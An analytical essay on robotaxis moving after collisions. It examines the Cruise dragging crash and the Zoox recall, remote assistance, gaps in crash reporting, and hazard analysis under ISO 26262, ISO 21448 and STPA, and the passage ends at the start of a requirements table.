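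Good camera coverage would help a remote operator decide. In San Francisco, a human might have recognized the woman's legs in the left side camera's view. Wood told NHTSA the next day that remote staff could detect a trapped pedestrian.

But a person can miss a hazard that is visible on the screen. Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs, watched the full nine-camera video with an adviser to the mayor on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, she noticed that the car moved again but not that it was dragging someone. The video played twice, over a poor connection. Raman was not a trained remote assistant, so this is weak evidence about how one would perform, but it shows that a viewer can overlook a pair of legs in one of nine small images.

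A remote assistant also needs the right camera views. For a meeting with the DMV on 13 October, Cruise prepared a six-camera recording that left out the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. After a collision, the assistant's screen should open with the views closest to the car's body and a replay, with sound, that starts before the impact. The assistant could then try to locate the person or object that the car touched. If the assistant can't locate it, the car should stay where it is.

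Whether a remote assistant can make this decision depends partly on training and authority. The assistant needs practice at recognizing a body from a strange angle, and permission to leave a car blocking a busy street without first justifying it to a manager. Koopman adds that remote staff should keep a log in real time, and that the response plan should specify what they hand over to the incident team. He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, since someone in the car could have noticed the impact and stopped the dragging. A remote assistant gets involved later than a safety driver would have and has a harder job.

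### Who can release a car today?

*Remote Back Seat Operators* is the most detailed official account of current practice, but it does not cover who may release a car after a collision, or how soon staff answer when one happens. All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The response times they did provide are one-way transmission delays:

| Company | Average delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
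|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | — |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | — |
| Nuro | 200 | — |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 to the vehicle | — |
| Zoox | — | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

A dash means the Senate report gives no figure. These numbers exclude the time a car waits for a free assistant and the time the assistant needs to understand the scene.

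In the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo remote assistant gave the car directions to the curb after the injured student had walked away, so Waymo lets remote staff help move a car after at least some collisions. At Zoox, a separate system that detects impacts alerts the remote team for closer review, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, faster than the Cruise car moved while dragging the woman.

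No federal standards govern remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the findings on 31 March and said the senator had urged NHTSA to investigate. It also said he was preparing legislation on where remote staff work, their qualifications, transmission delays and reporting. The announcement did not mention a rule for allowing a car to move again after a crash.

### Delay, overload and deference

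A transmission delay of 300 milliseconds hardly matters while the car is stopped, though Markey's office treats delay as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. Delay becomes relevant when the assistant approves a move, because the picture may be out of date. If May Mobility's worst-case delay occurred in both directions, one second would pass between the image and the car's response, and someone walking at 3 mph would cover more than 4 feet in that time. The car therefore has to check its surroundings again just before it moves, and cancel the move if anyone has come close.

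A stronger objection is that remote assistants could be overloaded. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. Suppose a power cut disables the traffic lights and 300 cars request help at once. If all 70 assistants are free and each request takes two minutes, the last 20 cars wait eight minutes before anyone looks at them, and one of those cars could have a person underneath.

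Collisions would add little to the workload. If each of the 3,000 cars drives 150 miles a day and touches something every 50,000 miles, as assumed earlier, the fleet has nine contacts a day. At 260 seconds each, they take up 39 minutes of staff time. A company could therefore put collisions at the front of the queue and reserve a few trained people for them. Moving collisions up the queue does not help if the network fails, which is another reason for the car to stay put if it gets no answer.

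It is harder to stop people from deferring to the software. An assistant who connects to a car and sees the label "side impact, low severity" may look for evidence that fits it. On 2 October, a label like that would have been wrong. Hiding the label until the assistant has located the person or object would make the check more independent but also slower.

The software can also act on incorrect information from remote staff. According to the Senate report, the NTSB found that a Waymo car did so when it passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but after a collision, this depends on the same perception system that may have just lost track of someone.

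After contact with what may be a person, it is safer to require approval from both the remote assistant and the software before the car moves. Both could still be wrong, particularly if they rely on the same cameras and the person is in a blind spot. In that case, someone at the scene has to look under the car.

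## Has the same hazard appeared in other robotaxis?

The same hazard has appeared in at least one other company's robotaxi. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, and fell to the ground beside it. Just afterward, the robotaxi drove off. It did not touch the rider again, but Zoox recalled the software because it could lose track of a person lying next to a stationary car.

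### The Zoox crash

The fullest account is Zoox's crash report, filed with NHTSA as *Report 30610-10711* (2025). Just before 8 pm, in clear weather, an empty Zoox car was slowing for a right turn while the rider traveled the same way in the curb lane. The car braked to a stop as the rider began to enter the intersection, and the rider ran into its right rear side and fell. The car then started to move, completed the turn, and stopped a short distance down the next street.

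The rider walked to the sidewalk with a chipped tooth and jaw pain, spoke to a member of Zoox's operations team, declined medical help and rode away.

The car turned toward the side the rider had hit, so its rear wheels could have run over the rider. Zoox did not publish how far the rider was from the wheels.

In its recall filing with NHTSA, Zoox said the defect affects only cars that are stopped, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 m/s (about 1.1 mph). If a vulnerable road user is lying in certain places right next to such a car, the software may in rare cases stop detecting them and resume driving. Zoox did not disclose the places or why detection fails there.

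Zoox gave two reasons why faster cars do not have this problem. One is that the software is very unlikely to lose track of a person while the car is moving. The other is that, if a collision put the person there, a separate system detects the impact and alerts remote staff.

The second reason is puzzling, because a collision had put the rider there on 8 May. Zoox did not say whether the detector registered the collision. Either it missed an impact that left someone on the ground, or its alert did not keep the car in place. Zoox says the detector notifies people, but does not say that the car waits for their answer.

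Zoox paused all its driverless operations after the crash and installed an update on 21 May, 13 days later. By contrast, Cruise's management had decided the day after its crash to keep the fleet running. The Zoox recall covers 270 vehicles, including test cars with human drivers, and software that had been in use since August 2024.

Zoox wrote in the filing only that the update addresses the issue. Knobloch's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* quotes a company statement that the update improves tracking and does more to prevent the car from moving when a vulnerable road user is near. Zoox has not explained how the second change works. If the car stays still only while it is tracking someone, that person loses the protection whenever the tracking fails.

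### How the two failures compare

| | Cruise, 2 October 2023 | Zoox, 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Person struck | Pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path | E-scooter rider who ran into the stopped car |
| Where the person was | In front of the car, then under it | On the ground next to the car |
| What the software lost | Her position, so it recorded a side impact | Detection of the rider |
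| What triggered movement | A pullover maneuver in response to the collision | Apparently, the turn it had already planned |
| What stopped the car | Mismatched wheel speeds, which the software took for a fault | Not published |
| Harm after the car first stopped | Dragged her about 20 feet | None reported |

In both cases, the car was stopped and a person was on the ground where its sensors had trouble detecting them. The car then started moving without determining where the person was.

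But the Cruise car was responding to a collision, whereas the Zoox car seems to have continued its trip. A better choice between a pullover and an emergency stop would therefore not have helped the e-scooter rider. The hazard can arise whenever a car starts moving from rest, not just during a pullover. A rule requiring the car to account for everyone it recently detected nearby before it sets off would cover both crashes.

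### What other robotaxis did after a collision

The table lists six other cases from official or news sources. It is a selection, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

| Case | What the car did after contact | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, metal barrier, 2024 | Tried to pull over and pushed the barrier along | The software, apparently |
| Baidu, pedestrian in Wuhan, July 2024 | Stationary in photographs | Not reported |
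| Hello, another vehicle in Zhuzhou, 28 November 2025 | Drove on for about 200 meters, according to a passenger | Disputed |
| Hello, two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, 6 December 2025 | Stationary in video while people lifted it | Bystanders and police lifted it; the rest is unknown |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, 23 January 2026 | Stayed in its lane, then moved to the curb | A remote assistant directed the move |
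| Tesla, plastic posts in Austin, August 2026 | Drove through them and continued | Unknown |

The Santa Monica collision is the best-documented case of a robotaxi waiting at the scene. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the child's age as nine and describes her injuries as minor. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and later stayed at the roadside until police cleared it to leave. Waymo mentions that the car moved to the curb, but not that a remote assistant directed it to. Neither account states how long the car waited or what the assistant checked before directing the move.

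NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) is mainly about whether the car was cautious enough near a school, but the agency also plans to investigate Waymo's "post-impact response". It has asked whether the car detected a collision and whether anyone verified it, and wants video that continues until the car reaches a stable stop. Waymo's answers are blank in the public copy of its reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether the car stayed put because it recognized the impact or for some other reason, such as the child still being in front of it.

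The Zhuzhou crash of 6 December looks the most like the San Francisco one, because a person ended up under the car. Hello, a Chinese bike-sharing company, had begun robotaxi trials in the city that August. In *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, Zhou and Lin describe footage of the car stopped at a crosswalk while bystanders and police lifted it to free the person. In *China’s first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care*, Ngo (2025) reports that two pedestrians needed intensive care.

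What the car did between the first contact and the start of the footage is unknown. It may have stopped as quickly as it could and stayed still, which would have been the right response, or it may have carried the person some distance. Hello's staff could take over its cars remotely at any time, according to Zhang's *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*, but no published account covers what they did that morning. By June 2026, police had commissioned technical tests of the vehicle and the service was still suspended, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026).

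Eight days before that crash, a passenger in Zhuzhou said her Hello robotaxi had hit another vehicle and then driven on to her destination. She noticed no sign of a remote takeover, but customer service later told her that a safety operator had intervened. Zhou and Lin report both accounts, and neither has been officially confirmed. If the company is right, a human may have approved driving away from the scene, which would be a different problem from a software error.

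The Baidu case adds little evidence. ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* describes images of a person sitting on the street in front of the car, which had evidently stopped by then, but the images cannot show whether it moved after the impact.

In Austin, a passenger filmed a Tesla robotaxi that crept toward a row of plastic posts, backed up, and then drove through them with a thud. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* could not establish whether a remote operator had approved the maneuver. Nobody was hurt, and Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* points out that the posts are meant to bend. The incident is weak evidence about collisions with people, since driving over a flexible post may be harmless. But doing so is safe only if the software or the operator has correctly identified what the car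 is hitting.

In the Waymo barrier case, a pullover caused damage with no pedestrian involved. Bauranov, a consultant and former aviation safety researcher, writes in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) that the barrier hooked onto the car, which scraped five parked vehicles before it stopped. As in San Francisco, the car tried to clear the road while what it had hit was still attached to or caught beneath it.

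Moving promptly can also work well. In May 2025, a car rear-ended a Zoox test vehicle at a traffic light in San Francisco. The human operator took over, completed the left turn and pulled over to exchange information, according to NHTSA's *Report 30610-11098* (2025). No one reported an injury. Most drivers would do the same after an ordinary bump from behind, and it keeps the intersection clear. But this operator was in the vehicle and could look around before moving it.

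### What US crash reports record

Bauranov writes that NHTSA's incident database shows robotaxis continuing to move after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He gives no count, and it would be hard to produce one from the reports.

The Zoox crash shows why searching only the data fields of crash reports can miss this hazard. In a published copy of the report, the fields give the car's speed as 0 mph, its movement as "Making Right Turn", and the injury as minor, which would suggest that someone had run into a stopped car. Those fields describe the car around the time of the impact. Only the free-text narrative records that it then drove away from a person on the ground.

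Companies write these narratives themselves, and many leave out what happened after the collision. In one report to NHTSA, Waymo describes an SUV hitting the back of its car and mentions the damage, but doesn't say whether the car stayed there. Bauranov adds that Tesla redacts its summaries and that Cruise omitted the dragging from its crash report.

California collects its own reports. The state's form, used in a Zoox filing with the California DMV (2025), has boxes for whether the vehicle was moving or stopped in traffic, which again describe the crash itself. The California DMV (2026) had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026. Even reading all of them would not show what happened after the impact in cases where the narrative ends there.

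Suppose that 100 narratives include 10 in which the car moved after the impact, 30 in which it stayed, and 60 that do not mention whether it moved. The true share of cars that moved could then be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, according to Bauranov, but calculating a rate per mile also requires a count of the times a car moved after an impact.

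The useful figure is how often a car moves after touching a vulnerable road user, before anyone or any system has established where that person is. A simple count of movements would not be enough either, because it would treat a car that clears an intersection after a minor bump the same as one that sets off beside a fallen cyclist. For each collision, regulators would need to record whether the car moved after first contact, who or what ordered the move, and where the person was at the time. NHTSA has asked Waymo for video that could provide some of this information, but only as part of one investigation.

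### Do companies learn from each other's crashes?

Bauranov argues that US regulators treat each robotaxi failure as one company's problem. He contrasts this with aviation. After an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, airlines around the world had to train pilots to handle high-altitude stalls, and Airbus replaced speed probes on all its A330 and A340 planes.

He wants Congress to let NHTSA issue safety directives to every company with automated vehicles on public roads. A directive would describe an unsafe behavior and set a deadline. Each company would then have to test its own vehicles for that behavior, correct any problem and demonstrate the result.

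Such a directive might have revealed the Zoox defect before the crash. Cruise filed its recall in November 2023, nine months before Zoox released the earliest software it later recalled. An order to test whether a car sets off while someone is lying beside or beneath it would have given Zoox a reason to put a dummy next to a stationary vehicle. A narrower order, about cars pulling over after misclassifying a collision, would probably have missed the defect, because the Zoox car was not pulling over. Bauranov's proposal to define the problem by what the vehicle does, rather than how its software is written, is therefore sensible.

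Bauranov's comparison with aviation is looser than he suggests. The directives he takes as his model normally apply to aircraft or parts of one design, whichever airline operates them. Robotaxi companies write their own software, so the same behavior can have different causes at different companies, and NHTSA would have to judge several sets of tests. Bauranov notes that the agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. But it would have few companies to deal with, since Waymo alone accounts for more than 95% of US robotaxi rides.

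Companies already share some information. Recall filings are public, and AVSC published its best practice on behavior after a crash two months before the Zoox collision. Zoox may have designed its impact detector in response to what happened to Cruise, or the design may be older. But Cruise's recall filing does not describe what the update changed, so other developers cannot copy the fix.

China may have gone further by demanding incident response reports from all robotaxi operators after the Zhuzhou crash. This claim comes from an AI-generated summary on the page of Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025). It needs a better source, because the summary wrongly states that the woman in San Francisco died.

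Bauranov also wants NHTSA to collect reports of near misses, which its crash reporting order excludes. If the San Francisco rider had fallen beside the Zoox car without touching it, the same defect could have put them in danger, and there might have been no crash to report.

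## Did Cruise's hazard analysis leave out the time after a collision?

Cruise did plan for the time after a collision, since it had a protocol for choosing between a pullover and an emergency stop. It is less clear whether its analysts considered that a pullover could drag a person, because Cruise has not published its hazard analysis, and neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent reviewed its safety processes. The claim that Cruise overlooked the hazard is an inference from the crash, which could also have happened if analysts had listed the hazard but relied on the wrong safeguard.

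### What GM and Cruise had published

GM's 2018 self-driving safety report, which covers the Cruise car, describes how the two companies looked for hazards. Their analysts asked how the car would stay safe if something broke, and how it would drive safely if nothing broke, given the roads, traffic and weather it would face. They used three main methods:

- **Hazard and operability study (HAZOP):** analysts go through a system's functions and ask how each could go wrong.
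- **Fault tree analysis:** they start from a hazard and trace it back to its causes.
- **Failure mode and effects analysis:** they start from a part or a design step and ask what happens if it fails.

A HAZOP could have found the danger of dragging someone, but only if the list of functions included "pull over after a collision" and the analyst thought of people outside the car. Asking what would happen if the car pulled over at the wrong time would soon have led the analyst to ask who might be near the wheels.

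GM's report has a page on post-crash behavior. After an impact, the car would typically brake to a controlled stop, alert an adviser at OnStar (GM's emergency call service), unlock its doors and turn on its hazard lights. The page does not mention pulling over, or a person the car has hit. GM took the topic from NHTSA's 2017 guidance, and Waymo's safety report (2020) has a similar heading, "Data Recording and Post-Crash Behavior". Developers therefore knew they had to say something about this phase.

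By December 2022, Cruise had added an option. Its Passenger Safety Plan for the California Public Utilities Commission repeated GM's introductory sentence on post-crash behavior almost word for word, but now the car would either "relocate to a safe stopping location" or stop immediately, depending on the severity of the crash (Cruise, 2022). Cruise called these its requirements for post-crash behavior, so somebody had considered the choice.

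The plan also says sensors alert the remote assistance team to a collision, and that Cruise sends staff to the scene of every significant one. It does not say the car waits for either. Its section on collisions is mostly about the car's structure, battery, airbags and seat belts, and it mentions people outside the car only as first responders and other third parties. This is weak evidence of a gap in the hazard analysis, because the state had asked for a plan to protect passengers.

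Cruise published its first safety report in November 2022. In its announcement, Cruise called the report a blueprint for a safe driverless service and outlined a safety management system, a company-wide framework for handling risk. Wessling (2022) writes in *How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* that the company aimed to identify, classify and mitigate the risks of driverless service. It had a review board of four outside experts and released software in two phases, first with a test operator in the car and then without one. Wessling's summary does not mention what a car does after a collision, though a short news article could easily omit that.

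### Three explanations

The table sets out three ways the hazard analysis could have led to the crash, and the record that would confirm each one.

| Explanation | What Cruise's records would contain | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise never listed the hazard | No entry for the car moving with a person under or against it | The full hazard log |
| Cruise listed it and believed it was under control | An entry that relies on the emergency stop, and so on knowing which side of the car was hit | The requirements for locating an impact, with their test results |
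| Cruise listed it and accepted it as too rare | An entry with an estimated frequency and a decision to accept the risk | The signed risk acceptance |

Only versions from before the crash would count, ideally those in use when Cruise began producing software with the collision subsystem in October 2021. According to GM's report, its engineers kept records linking each safety goal to its requirements, so such documents probably existed.

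### Did Cruise think the hazard was under control?

Cruise's collision protocol is the best evidence that the company had considered the danger. The protocol ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure someone and treated unidentified objects as possible people. It also kept the car in place after at least some frontal impacts, a rule Cruise would have had little reason to build if it had worried only about blocked traffic.

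Cruise's recall filing also fits this explanation, because it describes the pullover as a safety measure that was wrong for this collision. If the explanation is right, Cruise knew that some collisions required the car to stay still and expected the software to recognize those collisions.

But the protocol could have come from simpler reasoning. Frontal impacts tend to be more violent than side impacts, so a designer could have linked them to an emergency stop for that reason alone, without considering that someone might be under the car. Cruise's written rationale for its pullover criteria might show which explanation is right, but it is missing from the public version of Exponent's report.

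The public record shows no test of the impact label with a dummy lying close to the bumper, although the lidars' blind zone there was predictable from the shape of the car. We would expect Cruise to have run such a test if it had deliberately relied on the label to protect a trapped person. The day after the crash, staff proposed a software change to help the cars detect people close by or underneath, which seems more like adding a missing ability than repairing one it had already tested.

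Cruise also knew how to make a car wait for a human. According to its Passenger Safety Plan, if the car detected someone in the front seats, it would not operate until a remote assistant authorized it to continue. If a door opened during a ride, the car would come to an immediate, controlled stop. An analyst who had listed "person under the car" as a separate hazard could have applied the front-seat rule to it. Cruise didn't do this, which suggests that either nobody had listed the hazard or the emergency stop seemed to address it.

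The first two explanations may both be partly right, because a hazard log can describe a danger too broadly. Suppose an entry read "car moves after a severe collision", with the emergency stop as its safeguard. The log would then cover the San Francisco crash in general terms, but nobody would have asked whether the software could locate an impact with someone lying in the blind zone. This combined explanation seems the most likely because it accounts for both the careful protocol and the lack of any sign that Cruise tested its weakest assumption. But there is little evidence for it, and a single page of the hazard log could prove it wrong.

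### Complaints about stopped cars

Cruise had far more evidence that its cars could cause trouble by stopping than by moving. In comments to NHTSA, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) described cars that failed in travel lanes, entered a degraded state, and stayed in the lane until field staff retrieved them. This happened in most of the early incidents the city reported.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise cars braking hard and becoming immobilized on 12 December 2022, four days before the date on the Passenger Safety Plan. NHTSA's *Investigation* summary says that both problems can increase the risk of a crash, and that the danger of an immobilized car depends heavily on where it is and whether other drivers can see it.

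Companies update their hazard analyses with data from the road, so a problem that happens every week gets more attention than one that has never happened. By 2023, any proposal at Cruise to keep more cars stationary after a collision would have conflicted with complaints from its home city and concerns from its federal regulator. These pressures, like the North Beach incident, came too late to explain the original design, but they may help explain why nobody changed it.

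### Did Cruise accept the hazard as too rare?

The remarks that make Cruise sound as if it had accepted the risk all date from after the crash. Koopman cites the "insane hypothetical" remark and staff who called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track the pedestrian in such a collision. Another internal comment was that it would not be reasonable to expect the Nissan to hit her and throw her into the Cruise car's lane. Vogt justified keeping the fleet running by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case".

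These remarks show how Cruise's people thought about rarity after the crash, but they are not evidence that anyone had assessed the hazard and signed off on it beforehand.

The staff comments are also about how the pedestrian came to be in the lane, but moving with someone under the car is dangerous however they got there. A person can end up there after tripping off a curb or falling from a scooter. It is easy to foresee that a car that hits people will sometimes have one beneath it, even though the Nissan's part in this crash may have been hard to foresee. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

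Cruise's recall filing is evidence against the idea that the company deliberately accepted the hazard. Cruise needed about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations before it could estimate how often such a collision might recur. If its analysts had accepted the hazard as too rare to address, they should already have had an estimate, although Cruise may have wanted a better one after the crash.

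The eventual estimate was one such collision every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is very rare for a single car but not for a large fleet. At 100 miles per car per day, a fleet of 950 cars, the number in the recall, would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. A company that planned to expand could hardly have dismissed the hazard on those figures unless it had looked only at the risk per car.

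In its questions about reinstating Cruise's permits, the DMV asked for changes to the company's hazard analysis involving vulnerable road users. This suggests that the DMV suspected a weakness there, but not which one. It would have had reason to ask regardless of whether Cruise had overlooked the hazard, trusted the impact label too much or accepted the risk, and it might have asked the same question after any serious injury to a pedestrian.

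### How ISO 26262 can miss this phase

Carmakers look for hazards from faulty electronics with ISO 26262, an international standard for functional safety. Analysts start with a malfunction, such as a car accelerating when it should not, and combine it with an operational situation, such as waiting at a crosswalk while people walk past. They then rate the combination on three scales:

- **Severity:** how badly someone could be hurt, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
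- **Exposure:** how often the car is in that situation, from E0 (so unlikely as to be incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- **Controllability:** how well the driver or other people could avoid the harm, from C0 (easily) to C3 (hardly at all).

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least strict) to D (strictest), which sets how rigorously engineers must design and test the safeguard. Now take a car that sets off with someone trapped beneath it. The severity is S3. Controllability is C3, because the victim cannot get away and there is no driver to brake. The level then depends entirely on exposure:

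| Exposure | Rough meaning for one driver | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than once a year | A |
| E2 | A few times a year | B |
| E3 | Once a month or more | C |
| E4 | On almost every drive | D |

At Cruise's estimated rate, a car driving 100 miles a day would have such a collision once every 270 to 2,700 years. The situation itself may be more common, since the software would sometimes respond correctly, but an analyst would probably choose E1. The hazard would then get the lowest level despite having the worst possible ratings for severity and controllability. An analyst who chose E0 would not have to assign a level.

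This count measures exposure across all driving, but the post-collision software acts only after a collision. When that software has just detected contact with a pedestrian, someone may often be on the ground near the wheels. An analyst who counts across all driving can therefore see the danger as negligible even if it is common after pedestrian collisions.

A more basic problem is that ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car was designed to pull over. An analyst who followed the standard strictly could have checked whether the steering and brakes would keep working during a pullover without asking whether the car should pull over at all.

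Analysts can also overlook the same question because of the standard's idea of a safe state, which is a way of operating without unreasonable risk after a failure. Once they accept "stopped at the curb" as safe, the drive to the curb looks like part of the solution. GM's report describes fallback as a response to a problem with the self-driving system. Cruise likewise wrote in the Passenger Safety Plan that its cars would seek a minimal risk condition after a system failure or after leaving their operational design domain. The maneuver depended on how well the car could still drive and how urgently it had to respond.

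Neither criterion covers where people are, and Cruise's five degraded states didn't either. A fallback mode that analysts have checked against every sensor failure can still be dangerous when the sensors work and someone is lying against the bumper.

### How ISO 21448 can miss it

ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), was written to cover dangers that arise when nothing is broken. GM's report says the company used SOTIF analysis. Analysts look for a functional insufficiency and for a triggering condition that turns it into dangerous behavior.

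The San Francisco crash fits this pattern well. The insufficiency was that the lidars could barely detect a person lying close to the front of the car. The triggering condition was a pedestrian lying there with one leg raised. Together they led the software to record a side impact and drive off. The standard would have allowed Cruise to include this sequence in its hazard analysis.

The more likely problem is that analysts stop at the collision. In a typical analysis, an insufficiency causes the car to hit someone. The analyst treats the collision as the harm, writes a requirement to prevent it, and moves on to the next hazard. The dragging belongs to a second chain of events that starts with the collision, and someone has to decide to analyze that chain too.

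GM's published examples of SOTIF work, including six-way stops, object detection, and tests of difficult driving scenarios, all concern what happens before an impact. Its description of how the car detects and responds to events ends with maneuvers to avoid a crash. These are only examples, so GM's engineers may also have studied what happens after an impact.

ISO 21448 also requires a search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of, partly through testing. Road tests were unlikely to reveal this scenario. By mid-December 2022, Cruise's cars had driven nearly 5 million miles, of which just over 600,000 were without a human driver. If such a collision happens once every 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in 5 million miles is about 39%, and if it happens once every 100 million miles, the chance is about 5%. For the driverless miles alone, the chance is about 6% at the higher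 rate.

The driverless miles are probably a better guide than the supervised ones to what the car does after a collision. A test operator who feels a thump will normally take over, so the software seldom finishes its own response when someone is in the driver's seat. Millions of supervised miles can therefore provide a lot of evidence about how a car drives but very little about what it does after hitting someone. Cruise could have staged such collisions on a closed course or in simulation, but only if someone had thought to include a person under the car in the test.

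### Analysts who looked beyond the impact

Some engineers have studied what happens after the first contact. The makers of post-collision braking systems and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium both considered cars that had already crashed, but neither considered a person trapped under one. The analysis of hands pinned by factory robots comes closest to the San Francisco crash, because it covers what a machine's next movement would do to a person who is already trapped.

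GM and Cruise also considered electrical dangers after a crash. GM's report describes a system that cuts the battery's power in a crash, and a second disconnect under the rear seat for first responders. To design these, engineers had to consider how a wrecked car could still hurt a rescuer reaching into it. They could also have considered how the car could hurt someone by moving after the crash.

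## How can behavior after a collision be analyzed and shown to be safe?

A developer can start by analyzing the command that makes a stopped car move again. Cruise's software issued that command while a woman was under the car, and Zoox's software issued it while an e-scooter rider was on the ground next to the car. The example below analyzes the command for a hypothetical robotaxi on city streets, and ends with tests and part of a safety case. Its numerical limits are illustrative.

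### The states of a car after contact

An analyst can divide the post-collision phase into six states: contact suspected, stopping, held, cleared to move, moving, and released. In the held state, the car stands still and no other function can make it move. A car cleared to move has permission but has not yet set off. Release ends the phase, and the car may resume ordinary driving.

The table gives the evidence the car needs for each change of state, next to what happened in San Francisco.

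| Change of state | Evidence needed | Cruise car on 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to contact suspected | One signal that the car may have touched something | The software detected the collision |
| Contact suspected to stopping | No harmless cause, such as a mapped speed bump, explains the signal | The car was already braking |
| Stopping to held | All four wheels are still | The car stopped for 0.05 seconds and did not hold |
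| Held to cleared to move | Positive evidence that nobody is under or against the car, and approval from a remote assistant | Neither |
| Cleared to move to moving | A new check of the path within the last second | The software had lost the woman's position |
| Moving to held | The car reaches its stopping place, loses track of someone nearby, or meets unexplained resistance | Resistance at 3.8 seconds, but no braking until 5.8 seconds |
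| Held to released | Someone responsible confirms that people are safe and the car is fit to drive | Responders had to ask remote staff to keep the car parked |

A single signal is enough to begin the sequence that leads to a hold, but the car needs much stronger evidence to leave the hold. An expired timer, an empty camera view or a lost connection is not enough. A full model would also need a way to leave the hold at railway crossings and in live freeway lanes, where moving can be safer than staying.

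The hold has to be latched, meaning it stays on after the signal that triggered it ends. Cruise already used latches for broken equipment. Exponent quotes Cruise's definition of a degraded state as "the presence of one or more latched failures". In DS3, the state in which a car could still pull over, the car was supposed to shift into Park at the roadside and wait for a field team to retrieve it. A latched hold applies the same principle before the car drives to the roadside.

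Releasing a stopped car to drive again depends on people at the scene as well as on software. AVSC's revised guidance on how first responders deal with driverless cars distinguishes direct, indirect and informational interactions (AVSC, 2024). In this model, a responder kneeling beside the car needs a direct way to keep it stopped, and nobody should be able to release it remotely while that person is still there.

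### Applying STPA to the command to resume motion

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls the system, including the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask how it could cause harm if it is given, withheld, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why a controller might make each of these errors, often because it has an incorrect model of the situation.

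The losses here are injury to someone outside the car, injury in a second crash, and delay to emergency care. They arise from two hazards:

- The car moves while someone is under it, against it or in its path.
- The car stands where other traffic can hit it or where it blocks responders.

In the control diagram, the ADS sends the command to the motor and brakes and receives feedback from the cameras, lidars, wheels and any contact sensors. A remote assistant can approve or refuse the command, and a responder at the scene can keep the car immobilized.

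| Command to resume motion | Situation | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Given | A person is under the car or against a wheel | The car drags the person or runs over them |
| Withheld | The space around the car is clear, but the car is on a railway crossing or in an ambulance's way | A second crash, or a delay in treating someone |
| Given too early | The injured person is out, but a rescuer is still reaching under the car | The car injures the rescuer |
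| Sustained too long | The car catches someone, or meets resistance, after setting off | A brief contact becomes a dragging |

The command can also end too soon. If the car stops halfway across a railway track, it is in an even worse position than before it moved.

The San Francisco crash fits the first and last rows of the table because the software gave the command while the woman was under the car and continued it after the wheels met resistance.

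An analyst can fill in these rows without assuming that anything has broken, so the method avoids one weakness of analyses that begin with a malfunction. The analyst only has to consider the condition "person under the car", without imagining the Nissan, the raised leg or the lane edge.

Defining the command as "resume motion from rest", and not as "start a pullover", brings the Zoox crash into the same analysis.

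### Why would the software give an unsafe command?

Cruise's software had an incorrect track of the woman's location, based on lidar data from before the impact. The car's left side camera had newer evidence. A frame taken about 3.4 seconds after first contact, published by Exponent, shows her leg around the left rear wheel. In STPA terms, this feedback never reached the controller's model of the scene. The general cause is that the software cleared the car to move using information that the collision had made out of date.

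Koopman adds that automating what a car does after a collision requires "somewhat different prediction capabilities". This seems right, because a model trained on pedestrians who walk, wait and turn is unlikely to predict that one will lie still against a bumper.

The wrong map gave the software a false reason to move the car. A stored map can't show whether someone is lying in the street, so it should not influence whether a car is cleared to move, though it can influence where the car goes once cleared.

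The control diagram itself lacked a human check, because the software could restart the car without approval from remote staff.

The software also mistook the wheel mismatch for an equipment fault, which helps explain why the movement lasted as long as it did.

Attaching the requirements to the command to move is safer than fixing each of these causes separately with better lidar coverage, a more accurate map and faster staff. After those fixes, any cause the analysts had missed could still set the car moving. Requirements on the command keep the car still even when the software's estimate of the situation is wrong in some new way.

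### Requirements and tests

| Requirement | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
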